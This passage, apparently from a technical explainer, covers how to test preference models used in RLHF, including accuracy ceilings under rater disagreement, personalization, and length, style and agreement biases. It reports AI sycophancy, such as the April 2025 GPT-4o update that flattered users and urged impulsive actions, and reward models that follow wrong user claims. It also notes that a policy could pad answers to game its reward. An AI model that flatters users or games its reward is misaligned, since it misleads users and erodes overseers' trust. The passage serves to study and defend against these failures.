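| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The accuracy of the model trained on HelpSteer3 dropped by about 18 points when it was tested on HH-RLHF. Part of the drop is because HH-RLHF is harder to predict, since even a model trained on it gets only 72.6%. The other 12 points or so were lost because the model was trained on different data. Across all the pairings of datasets, including three for harmlessness and a second family of models, the average loss from training on different data was 5.2 points.

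A builder who looks only at the original test set can also choose the wrong model. Le's team trained two more versions on HelpSteer3 prompts, with labels from a smaller model instead of people. One used the standard loss, and the other added a term that encouraged confident predictions. The standard version scored higher on HelpSteer3's own test set (75.7% to 71.9%) but lower on HH-RLHF (54.4% to 61.0%) and UltraFeedback (68.7% to 71.5%).

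The datasets in these experiments differ in several ways at once. The average preferred response is 389 tokens long in HelpSteer3 and 56 in HH-RLHF, the prompts differ, and different people or models supplied the labels. Le and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of these differences. Someone building a preference model for a single project can separate them by holding out raters, dates and policies one at a time.

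### New raters, later dates and new policies

To test a model on new raters, the builder keeps every comparison by certain raters out of training. *LoRe* (2025), a method for fitting preference models to individual users, reports one accuracy for new comparisons by users in the training data and another for users it has never seen. It is also useful to record accuracy for each rater. If a model gets 75% on raters who supply 90% of the labels and 45% on the rest, its overall accuracy is 72%, although it does worse than chance on the second group. *PEBS* (2026) describes the problem as fitting an average rater who corresponds to no actual person. The number of held-out raters matters more here than the number of comparisons, because even ten thousand labels from two people test the model on only two raters.

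**Later dates.** The builder trains on comparisons up to a certain month and tests on later ones. If accuracy falls on the later comparisons, part of the reason may be that raters' standards have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models that hadn't changed in that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among voters the researchers could track over time, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain it. But among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

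Old comparisons may therefore stay usable for longer than old ratings. A label such as "safe" or "4 out of 4" from 2023 may reflect a more lenient standard than the same label today, whereas "A is better than B" seems to have stayed reliable. However, the evidence concerns which model wins overall, and people could come to prefer shorter answers, for example, without changing how often one particular model beats another. Changing standards can also affect which comparisons are kept. NVIDIA dropped any pair that an annotator had marked as having no valid response, so stricter annotators would cause more pairs to be dropped.

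A preference model has to score what the current policy writes, which may look quite unlike the test set. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on ready-made pairs can mislead for this reason. More data from the old policy won't necessarily help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a network which can't represent human preferences exactly has to trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others, and training makes it most accurate on the kinds it sees most often. Once the policy changes, a different trade-off would be better, even if the original data had been unlimited. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) notes that calibration is defined for one distribution of comparisons and may fail on another.

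The direct test is to have the current policy write two responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts and ask people to choose between them. At $1.50 per comparison, this costs $1,500 and gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The preference model's accuracy will probably be lower than on the old test set, but this may only be because the new responses are closer in quality. The builder should therefore compare the accuracy with the average win rate that the model's score gaps predict. If the model predicts 66% and gets 65%, its scores are still reliable on average. If it predicts 80% and gets 65%, it is over-confident about the responses it will be rewarding, and the builder should collect fresh comparisons before training the policy further.

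## How much accuracy is possible when people disagree

A preference model that gets 65% of held-out comparisons right may be poor or close to the best any model could do. To tell which, a builder has to know how often people disagree about the same comparison.

### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B, and the test label comes from one rater picked at random. A preference model makes the same prediction whoever the rater is, so it does best by predicting the majority's choice. Its expected accuracy on that pair can't exceed max(p, 1 − p), which is 70% if 70% of raters prefer A.

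With one label per pair, nobody can observe p, but many projects measure how often two raters agree. Two random raters both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two randomly chosen raters agree 58% of the time on the 70/30 pair. This is below the 70% ceiling for a model because the ideal model always picks the majority's choice, while a random rater sometimes picks the minority's.

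Working back from average agreement to the ceiling also requires knowing where the disagreement lies. Two very different patterns produce an average agreement of 73%:

| Pattern of disagreement | How raters split | Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over all pairs | 84/16 on every pair | 73% | 84% |
| Gathered in some pairs | 50/50 on 54% of pairs, unanimous on the rest | 73% | 73% |

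The 84% comes from solving the formula for p, which gives (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2. In the other row, agreement and ceiling are both 50% on the split pairs and 100% on the rest, so their averages match. These are the highest and lowest possible ceilings at 73% agreement, because the ceiling on any single pair is at least as high as agreement, and mixing pairs with different splits can only lower the average ceiling for a given average agreement.

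Published papers have used both ends of this range. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound and concludes that a model with 65.7% accuracy has closed most of the gap. But the formula puts the ceiling between 71% and 83%, so the model could have 6 to 17 points left to gain. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning, assumes that every item is equally noisy. With three possible labels, it calculates a ceiling of 84% from 71.7% agreement.

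It takes at least four labels per pair to tell whether disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in those where raters are equally likely to choose either response. Three aren't enough. If a rater picks the first response with probability p, two raters agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p) and three are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), so either figure determines the other. With four labels and 73% agreement, raters split 2–2 on 11% of pairs if disagreement is evenly spread and on 20% if it is concentrated. Four labels on each of 300 test pairs would cost $1,800 at $1.50 each. The Community Alignment dataset from Zhang and colleagues already has at least ten annotators on more than 2,500 sets of responses.

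The derivation assumes that both raters come from the same population as the test labels. Suppose 80% of one group prefers A and 80% of another prefers B. Two people from different groups agree only 32% of the time, yet a model built for either group could predict that group's choices correctly 80% of the time. The formula therefore can't be applied directly to the 63% agreement between Bai's researchers and crowdworkers.

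Small panels can also make the ceiling look too high. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, has five raters per pair and uses the average share of votes on the winning side, 74.1%, as one ceiling. If five raters voted at random, 69% of their votes would still fall on the winning side on average, so much of that figure could be due to chance. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the ceiling from half of each item's raters and scoring predictions on the other half. A model score above that ceiling then prompts a check for leaked labels or a faulty estimate before the model is called superhuman.

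The maximum accuracy also depends on how many votes are combined into each label. If 84% of people prefer one response, a majority of three raters will pick it 93% of the time, so a model tested on majority labels could reach 93% on such pairs. If people are evenly split, the maximum stays at 50% however many vote.

### Agreement in the main datasets

OpenAI measured agreement among two groups of labellers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The first group had produced the training data. The second came from the same vendors but had not produced any training data or taken the screening test. For *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, people labelled 300 samples as a check.

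| Comparisons | Raters | Agreement between two raters | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Hired labellers | 72% | 72–83% |
| Instructions, OpenAI | Screened, produced the training data | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| Instructions, OpenAI | Unscreened, produced none of it | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| Research reports | Three experts per pair | 71.4% | 71–83% |
| *TaP* samples | Annotators on 300 samples | nearly 80% | 80–89% |

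These figures depend on the responses as much as on the raters. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% when both summaries came from the same policy to about 80% when one was a human reference and the other came from a weaker model. An accuracy ceiling measured on old comparisons will therefore be too high for a policy whose responses have become more alike.

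Stiennon's data also suggest where in the range the ceiling lies, probably near 83% for those summaries. Replacing one labeller's choice with the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. That is close to the 78% expected if every pair had the same split, whereas agreement would not have risen if all disagreement were in 50/50 pairs. The estimate assumes that labellers and researchers had the same tastes, and it relies on the limited set of pairs with enough shared labels.

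Other published figures use different measures. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four responses, so guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Raters chose opposite sides, with at least one of them expressing a clear preference, on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

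### Slips and lasting differences

When labels split 70/30 between A and B, everyone may prefer A but choose B by mistake 30% of the time, or 70% of people may always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. More labels help with mistakes, because the majority converges on what everyone wants, but if people really differ, more labels only measure the split more precisely. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, makes a similar distinction between random variation and systematic variation, which a model can learn.

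Asking the same person the same question twice separates slips from differences between people. If people repeat their own choices 82% of the time, that corresponds to a slip on one answer in ten. If they agree with one another only 73% of the time, the 9-point gap comes from differences between people.

There is evidence for both causes. Stiennon's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed, so closer attention or persuasion removed most of their disagreement. *Diverging Preferences*, by contrast, traced over 75% of the disagreements in samples of contested pairs to things like level of detail, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%. However, the study inferred these reasons from the text without asking the raters, so it can't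 show whether the same people would have chosen the same way again.

Some ratings don't reflect a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM where the same person had rated both. In 20% of the pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

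Such inconsistencies do not always cancel out. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Both datasets also use ratings, which tend to be less consistent than comparisons.

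### A 60/40 split under one pooled score

Suppose that 60% of users want short answers, 40% want long ones, and everyone always chooses the answer they want. A preference model trained on everyone's comparisons minimises its loss by predicting a 60% chance that a user will choose the short answer, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The model is then perfectly calibrated, and its 60% accuracy is the highest possible.

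This score causes problems when a policy is trained against it. If the reward includes a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds of a short answer by exp(0.41 / β). Suppose the policy starts out writing short and long answers equally often. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon's group used, the odds become about 3,300 to 1, so almost every answer is short, even for the 40% of users who prefer long ones. With β at 1, the policy would write short answers 60% of the time, but it would also learn much less from every other difference in score.

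### Soft labels and predicted spread

One remedy is to train on soft labels, which are set to the share of raters who preferred each response. In the length example, training on soft labels produces the gap of 0.41, while training on majority labels keeps widening the gap.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of label on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Soft labels raised accuracy on a test of human preferences from 57.1% to 59.3% after training on MultiPref, and from 60.3% to 60.9% after training on HelpSteer3. With HelpSteer3, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities (the Brier score) also fell from 0.285 to 0.267, but always predicting 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. Votes can also come from other preference models instead of people, as in one of the four datasets used in *Pairwise Calibrated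 Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

A soft label of 0.5 could mean that everyone finds two responses about equal or that people are sharply divided. A model that gives each response a single score represents both cases as a small gap between the scores. *Diverging Preferences* therefore trains a model to predict a mean and a spread for each response. On MultiPref, this model was about as accurate as an ordinary one (66.4% compared with 66.3%), but it was better at identifying divisive pairs. On a measure of this where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.46 and 0.48 for the ordinary model. Predicting the spread can't raise the accuracy ceiling, because the model still has to pick one response for everybody. It can show a builder where that choice will leave many people unhappy.

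Comparisons alone don't pin down the spread. If each response's quality follows a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s, then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((rA − rB) / √(sA² + sB²))

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged, so Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements place a response above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one, its mean is 0.5 and its spread is 0.5. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5 but the spread is 2, so opinions of the response vary far more.

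With threshold labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an AI judge, the accuracy of the model trained on MultiPref rose from 71.7% to 80.4% on RewardBench but fell from 59.3% to 58.2% on human preferences. The model trained on HelpSteer3 gained 4.4 points on RewardBench and 0.5 points on human preferences. The ordinary models were trained without the judge's labels, so this extra information may explain the RewardBench gains better than the predicted spread does. Because the labels came from a single AI score per response, the spread may partly measure how hard that score is to predict.

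The predicted spread can also help in choosing between responses. In best-of-N sampling, Fang's team got better results by subtracting a multiple of the spread from the mean score, though another preference model judged those results. In the length example, this rule might favour a medium-length answer that few people dislike.

### Fitting the score to each user

If the model knows which kind of answer a user wants, the ceiling in the length example rises from 60% to 100%, less any slips. Training a separate model for each person would take far too many comparisons. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, instead build every user's score from a few shared components:

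score for user i = λi1 × φ1 + λi2 × φ2 + … + λiJ × φJ

The network learns the components φ from everyone's comparisons, and only the weights λ differ between users. One component might measure brevity, with a positive weight for people who want short answers and a negative one for people who want long ones. A new user answers 10 to 20 questions, each chosen because its answer is the hardest to predict from the current weights. With the components fixed, finding the weights is an ordinary logistic regression. In tests, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

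The team tried the method on 28 volunteers, who each made 15 choices to set their weights and 15 more as a test. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. The study did not include answers fitted to somebody else's weights, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would like. The other experiments used language models to simulate users, because few datasets have many people judging the same pairs.

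Personalisation also requires stable preferences. If one in five of a user's answers is a mistake, five questions about length would still identify the right group 94% of the time. But someone with no settled view would get weights that reflect passing circumstances, so it makes sense to repeat a few questions before relying on the result, in line with the advice from Ghafouri and colleagues.

### Personalized RewardBench

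*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether preference models can predict what a particular person wants. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covers these points and another that avoids them. Human annotators scored how well the responses met the user's wishes, giving those that cover the points 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the others 1.4 to 1.5.

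In the main test, models saw the question and the responses but nothing about the user. The best, again Gemini 3 Flash, got 72% to 76% right depending on the subject. When it was also given the user's list, it got 98% to 99%. A model that knows nothing about the user can't personalise, so the lower figures mostly measure how far one person's wishes overlap with everyone's, though Ma's team reads the gap as a failure to personalise. The rejected responses were also somewhat worse in general, with helpfulness scores of 4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A simple classifier that saw only function words, such as "the" and "of", was right 61% to 65% of the time.

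Adding a user's past questions to the prompt made ordinary preference models less accurate. The models did better when another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. Ma's team also trained several personalised methods on Chatbot Arena data. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three subjects.

| Method | 3-billion-parameter base | 8-billion-parameter base |
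|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no profile | 70.4% | 59.2% |
| Bradley-Terry with profile | 68.5% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe with profile | 67.1% | 59.9% |
| GPO with profile | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| VPL with profile | 56.3% | 66.6% |
| PAL with profile | 52.7% | 55.3% |

The plain model on the smaller base did best overall. The test disadvantages the personalised methods, though, because several of them normally learn from many choices by the same user and here had to work from a written profile. Ma and colleagues say in one place that the model in the top row had no profile and in another that it received some user context, so it may not be purely pooled.

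Each label in the benchmark follows from a written list, so the benchmark contains little of the disagreement found among real raters. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that preference models trained on human ratings of personalised answers reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately, and the paper argues that the user an answer was personalised for should ideally judge it.

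### A limit on any single score

A pooled score can fall short of the ceiling derived above. Imagine three equal groups of people who rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Predicting the majority's choice for each pair would be right 67% of the time. But any set of scores ranks the responses, and every ranking goes against the majority on at least one of the three pairs, so the best possible accuracy is 56%.

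Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse such cycles. They split a preference model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the network's internal representation treats different responses as the same. The agreement cost arises when no set of scores fits the pooled preferences that the network can distinguish. In the example, fitting each majority requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. These gaps add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but the differences between three scores, taken in the same order, always add up to zero.

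A representation that doesn't distinguish A from C hides the cycle but gets that pair wrong. A richer one reduces the embedding loss but exposes the cycle. In experiments with jokes, sushi rankings and other data, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail. This is weak evidence for choosing a smaller network. The scoring layer can always ignore extra detail, so with perfect training and unlimited data a richer representation can't do worse in total. The rise in loss probably comes from imperfect fitting. The loss from disagreement is a firmer result, since neither a larger network nor more comparisons can remove it while the model gives everyone the same scores.

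### The case for one pooled score

Pooling raters' judgements is still a sensible default. On most pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, raters did not take clearly opposite sides, and on questions of fact or working code there is little personal taste to model. A builder with 20,000 comparisons from 2,000 people has only ten per person, far too few to train a separate model for each, while a pooled model learns from all of them and averages out many of their mistakes. Dong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, with one rater per comparison, a model trained on pooled preferences ranks two responses as the majority would.

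Some decisions should also be the same for everyone. For example, an assistant should not help with a bank robbery just because the user prefers compliant answers. Where tastes do differ, the prompt can often specify what the user prefers. A pooled model that has learned to reward following instructions can favour a short answer for someone who asked for one, so a length setting in the product would serve both groups in the 60/40 example without a separate score for each user.

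## Testing for reliance on length, style and flattery

Even a preference model with accuracy close to the ceiling may pick the right responses for the wrong reasons. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 65% of a project's comparisons, partly because longer answers tend to cover more. A program that only counts words would then get 65% on held-out comparisons, because a random split gives the test set the same pattern as the training set. A neural network can learn this shortcut too, and average accuracy won't show it. The two models below are invented:

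| | Longer response preferred (65% of pairs) | Shorter response preferred (35% of pairs) | All pairs | How often the model picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 72% | 72% | 57% |
| Model B | 90% | 39% | 72% | 80% |

Model B does worse than chance when people preferred the shorter response, and a policy trained against it could raise its score by padding its responses. The simplest test is therefore to report accuracy separately for comparisons where people preferred the shorter response and those where they preferred the longer one. The same test works for any feature a program can count, such as headings or emoji.

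Some bias towards length can make a model's predictions more accurate, though. When a model has no other basis for choosing between two responses, predicting that people will prefer the longer one is right more often than not, so even a good model may pick it more often than people do. A fairer check is to run the usual calibration test on pairs grouped by their difference in length. If the model gives the longer response an 80% chance on average and people chose it 65% of the time, the model overrates length. If the two figures match, the model has learned people's taste correctly, and the builder has to decide whether a policy should cater to it.

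### Length in the WorldPM models

In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues split their held-out forum comparisons by whether the longer or the shorter answer had more votes. Early in training, accuracy was 82% where the longer answer had more and 57% where the shorter one did. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model learned almost at once that longer answers usually get more votes, and later training mainly improved its accuracy on the exceptions.

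The team also measured how closely choices followed length, using the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If the responses appear in random order, the coefficient equals twice the share of choices that went to the longer response, minus one. In the table above, it is 0.3 for people and 0.6 for model B. The WorldPM models' choices consistently followed length more closely than the forum users' votes did, although the gap tended to shrink with more data and larger models. Formatting influenced both people and models less than length did.

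Wang's team concludes that the models relied too much on length. But part of the gap may just reflect sensible guessing on pairs the models couldn't yet judge, and that part would also shrink as they improved. As training went on, the models also picked shorter responses on average when choosing the best of 256 for a prompt, and the 72-billion-parameter model picked shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model.

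### Style control

Style control is a regression that estimates how much of a result comes from length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it for ranking the chatbots on Chatbot Arena. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a strength for each chatbot in place of a score. Style control adds four terms:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(strength_A − strength_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

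The z terms compare the two responses' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each term is the difference between the two responses' counts divided by the sum of those counts, then normalised. Before normalisation, a 20-token difference gives a value of 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40. The regression fits the strengths and the γ coefficients together.

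In the regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's wins about 56% of the time. When length was left out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so lists owed much of their apparent appeal to appearing in longer answers. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

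To evaluate preference models, Wang's team replaced the difference in strength with the score gap:

log-odds that A wins = α × score gap + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄

The regression fits α and the β coefficients to the test labels, so every preference model gets the best available adjustment for style, and none can beat another just by matching the raters' taste for long answers. A negative length coefficient means the score gives length more weight than these raters do, and a positive one means it gives length too little.

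The adjustment changed the WorldPM models' loss considerably on Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, but barely on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed guidelines. Wang's team suspects that strict quality control made HelpSteer2's labels less sensitive to style.

Arena, as the ranking site is now called, later added emoji and tone to length and formatting as features of style, using an AI model to classify tone. "Very positive" responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even "very negative" responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

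These effects also vary by task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site made the ordinary ranking the default for search again in August 2025 because style had different effects on search tasks. A builder should therefore fit the coefficients separately for each kind of task.

The regression can't show whether length itself wins votes. If a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, the regression attributes some of the effect of quality to length. Experiments that change one feature and hold the rest fixed give clearer evidence.

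### Biases in leading preference models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments on five scalar preference models. Three were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, including the one then leading RewardBench 2. The fourth came from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

To test for reliance on length, the team used school mathematics problems. A language model wrote a correct solution to each (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Padding doesn't change whether a solution is correct, so it shouldn't change how often a model prefers the correct solution to the incorrect one, but it did for all five models. The DeBERTa model was at chance on solutions of normal length but usually preferred the correct one once it was padded.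 Padding had the opposite effect on several newer models, which sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

To test for overconfidence, the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. Adding this phrase to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, every model preferred the one stated without doubt. This fits the earlier finding that a preference model can favour a well-written false answer over an honest admission of not knowing.

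The team also moved the correct answer around within a list of options. Results varied by 2% to 28% depending on its position.

Bias towards particular models' writing is harder to measure. Fein's team took 4,800 responses written by 24 language models and calculated how probable each response was under each of ten language models. They subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's figure. A high result means the response reads more like that model's writing than the others'. They then correlated these results with the preference models' scores.

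The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but each preference model's rankings had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with resemblance to some language models' writing. Squaring these suggests that resemblance to one model's writing can account for 4% to 16% of the variation in rankings. The correlations persisted under different ways of measuring resemblance. They don't prove bias, because some models write better answers than others, and responses that resemble theirs may deserve higher scores. A builder choosing between policies from different model families should still confirm the choice with human comparisons.

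### Agreement with the user

Agreement needs separate treatment because it is often the correct response. For example, an assistant should agree with a user who correctly names the capital of Australia. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user who needed a correction, and human labellers reward it to some extent.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A logistic regression on these features predicted people's choices correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases raised a response's chance of being preferred and was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness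 also raised that chance, but no single feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points.

That analysis doesn't distinguish deserved agreement from flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge whether a user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more with the claim than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less.

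| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 points | +19.6 points | +3.3 points |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

In every dataset, the most common result was a tie, where both responses agreed with the user equally. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment, so people's general preference for agreement is modest. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, perhaps because they were judging answers to their own messages. The three datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions,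 so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who did the labelling.

If most users in the training data are right, a preference model may learn to favour agreement without checking the user's claim. Fein's team tested for this by adding a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions that each preference model answered correctly without a suggestion, so an ideal model would follow 0% of the wrong suggestions and 100% of the right ones.

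| Preference model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model's choices depended heavily on the user's opinion. The DeBERTa model followed right and wrong suggestions about equally often, so any suggestion seemed to disrupt its choices. The Skywork Llama model, which led RewardBench 2, still followed almost a third of the wrong suggestions.

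### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

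OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the combined changes in the update had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separated these causes. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

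Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they weren't required to check for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

The trial had the same weakness as a random split of comparisons. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added to training. If people tend to reward flattery in the moment, a model trained to flatter will do well in such a trial. OpenAI has since said it will include sycophancy tests in its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial results look good.

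### Remedies

The most direct fix is to balance the data. In the example with the 65/35 split, giving each comparison won by the shorter response a weight of 1.86 makes length useless as a predictor on its own. For agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the balance separately for valid and invalid claims, then reweighting. WorldPM's slow progress on the exceptions suggests that giving them more weight would help, though Wang's team didn't test this. If longer answers really are better on average, balancing teaches the model to undervalue the extra content.

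Another remedy adds ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the unwanted feature. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* why more ordinary comparisons won't fix the problem. A feature such as emoji can predict the winner directly or correlate with real qualities that do. Both patterns come from the data source, so a larger sample from it contains them too. This theory assumes a model with fixed features. The WorldPM networks can learn new features, which may be why they became less dependent on length with more data.

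In training, each response in a tie counts as the winner half the time. If m is the score gap between them, the loss is:

−½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss on a tie is lowest when m, the gap between the two scores, is zero, and its slope is ½ × tanh(m / 2). A tie that the model already scores as equal therefore has no effect on training, while one with a gap of 2 has a slope of 0.38. Moya's team uses this to choose ties efficiently. The team scores a large pool of candidate ties with a model trained on the ordinary comparisons and keeps those with the widest gaps.

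In one test, a 1-billion-parameter model recommended hotels. Which hotel was better depended on factors such as price, distance and star rating. Irrelevant details, such as the building's age, correlated positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. The model got 92.1% right with 500 ties chosen by score gap, compared with 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random. When the irrelevant feature was the number of emoji, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

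Both models were policies trained by direct preference optimization, but the approach also worked on a small preference model with artificial data. In the experiments, the researchers could change the irrelevant features without affecting quality, an advantage that real projects lack. Deleting emoji is easy, but shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the network instead. Their method, CausalRM, splits the network's internal representation of a response into two parts and calculates the score from only one. A second scoring layer is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. The aim is to keep what causes people's preferences in the scoring part and incidental features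 like length in the other.

To test CausalRM, Yang's team added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the HH-RLHF training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. The phrase lowered a standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, and CausalRM's by only 1.7 points, to 70.6%. On ordinary HH-RLHF data, CausalRM scored 72.3% and the standard model 70.6%.

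It's less clear that the method separates causes from incidental features. The planted phrase predicts the training labels, so keeping it in the part that sets the score lowers the training loss. The robustness may come largely from a separate penalty on how much information that part can hold. InfoRM, an older method that relies on such a penalty, lost only 4.0 points. A fixed opening phrase is also much simpler than real flattery.

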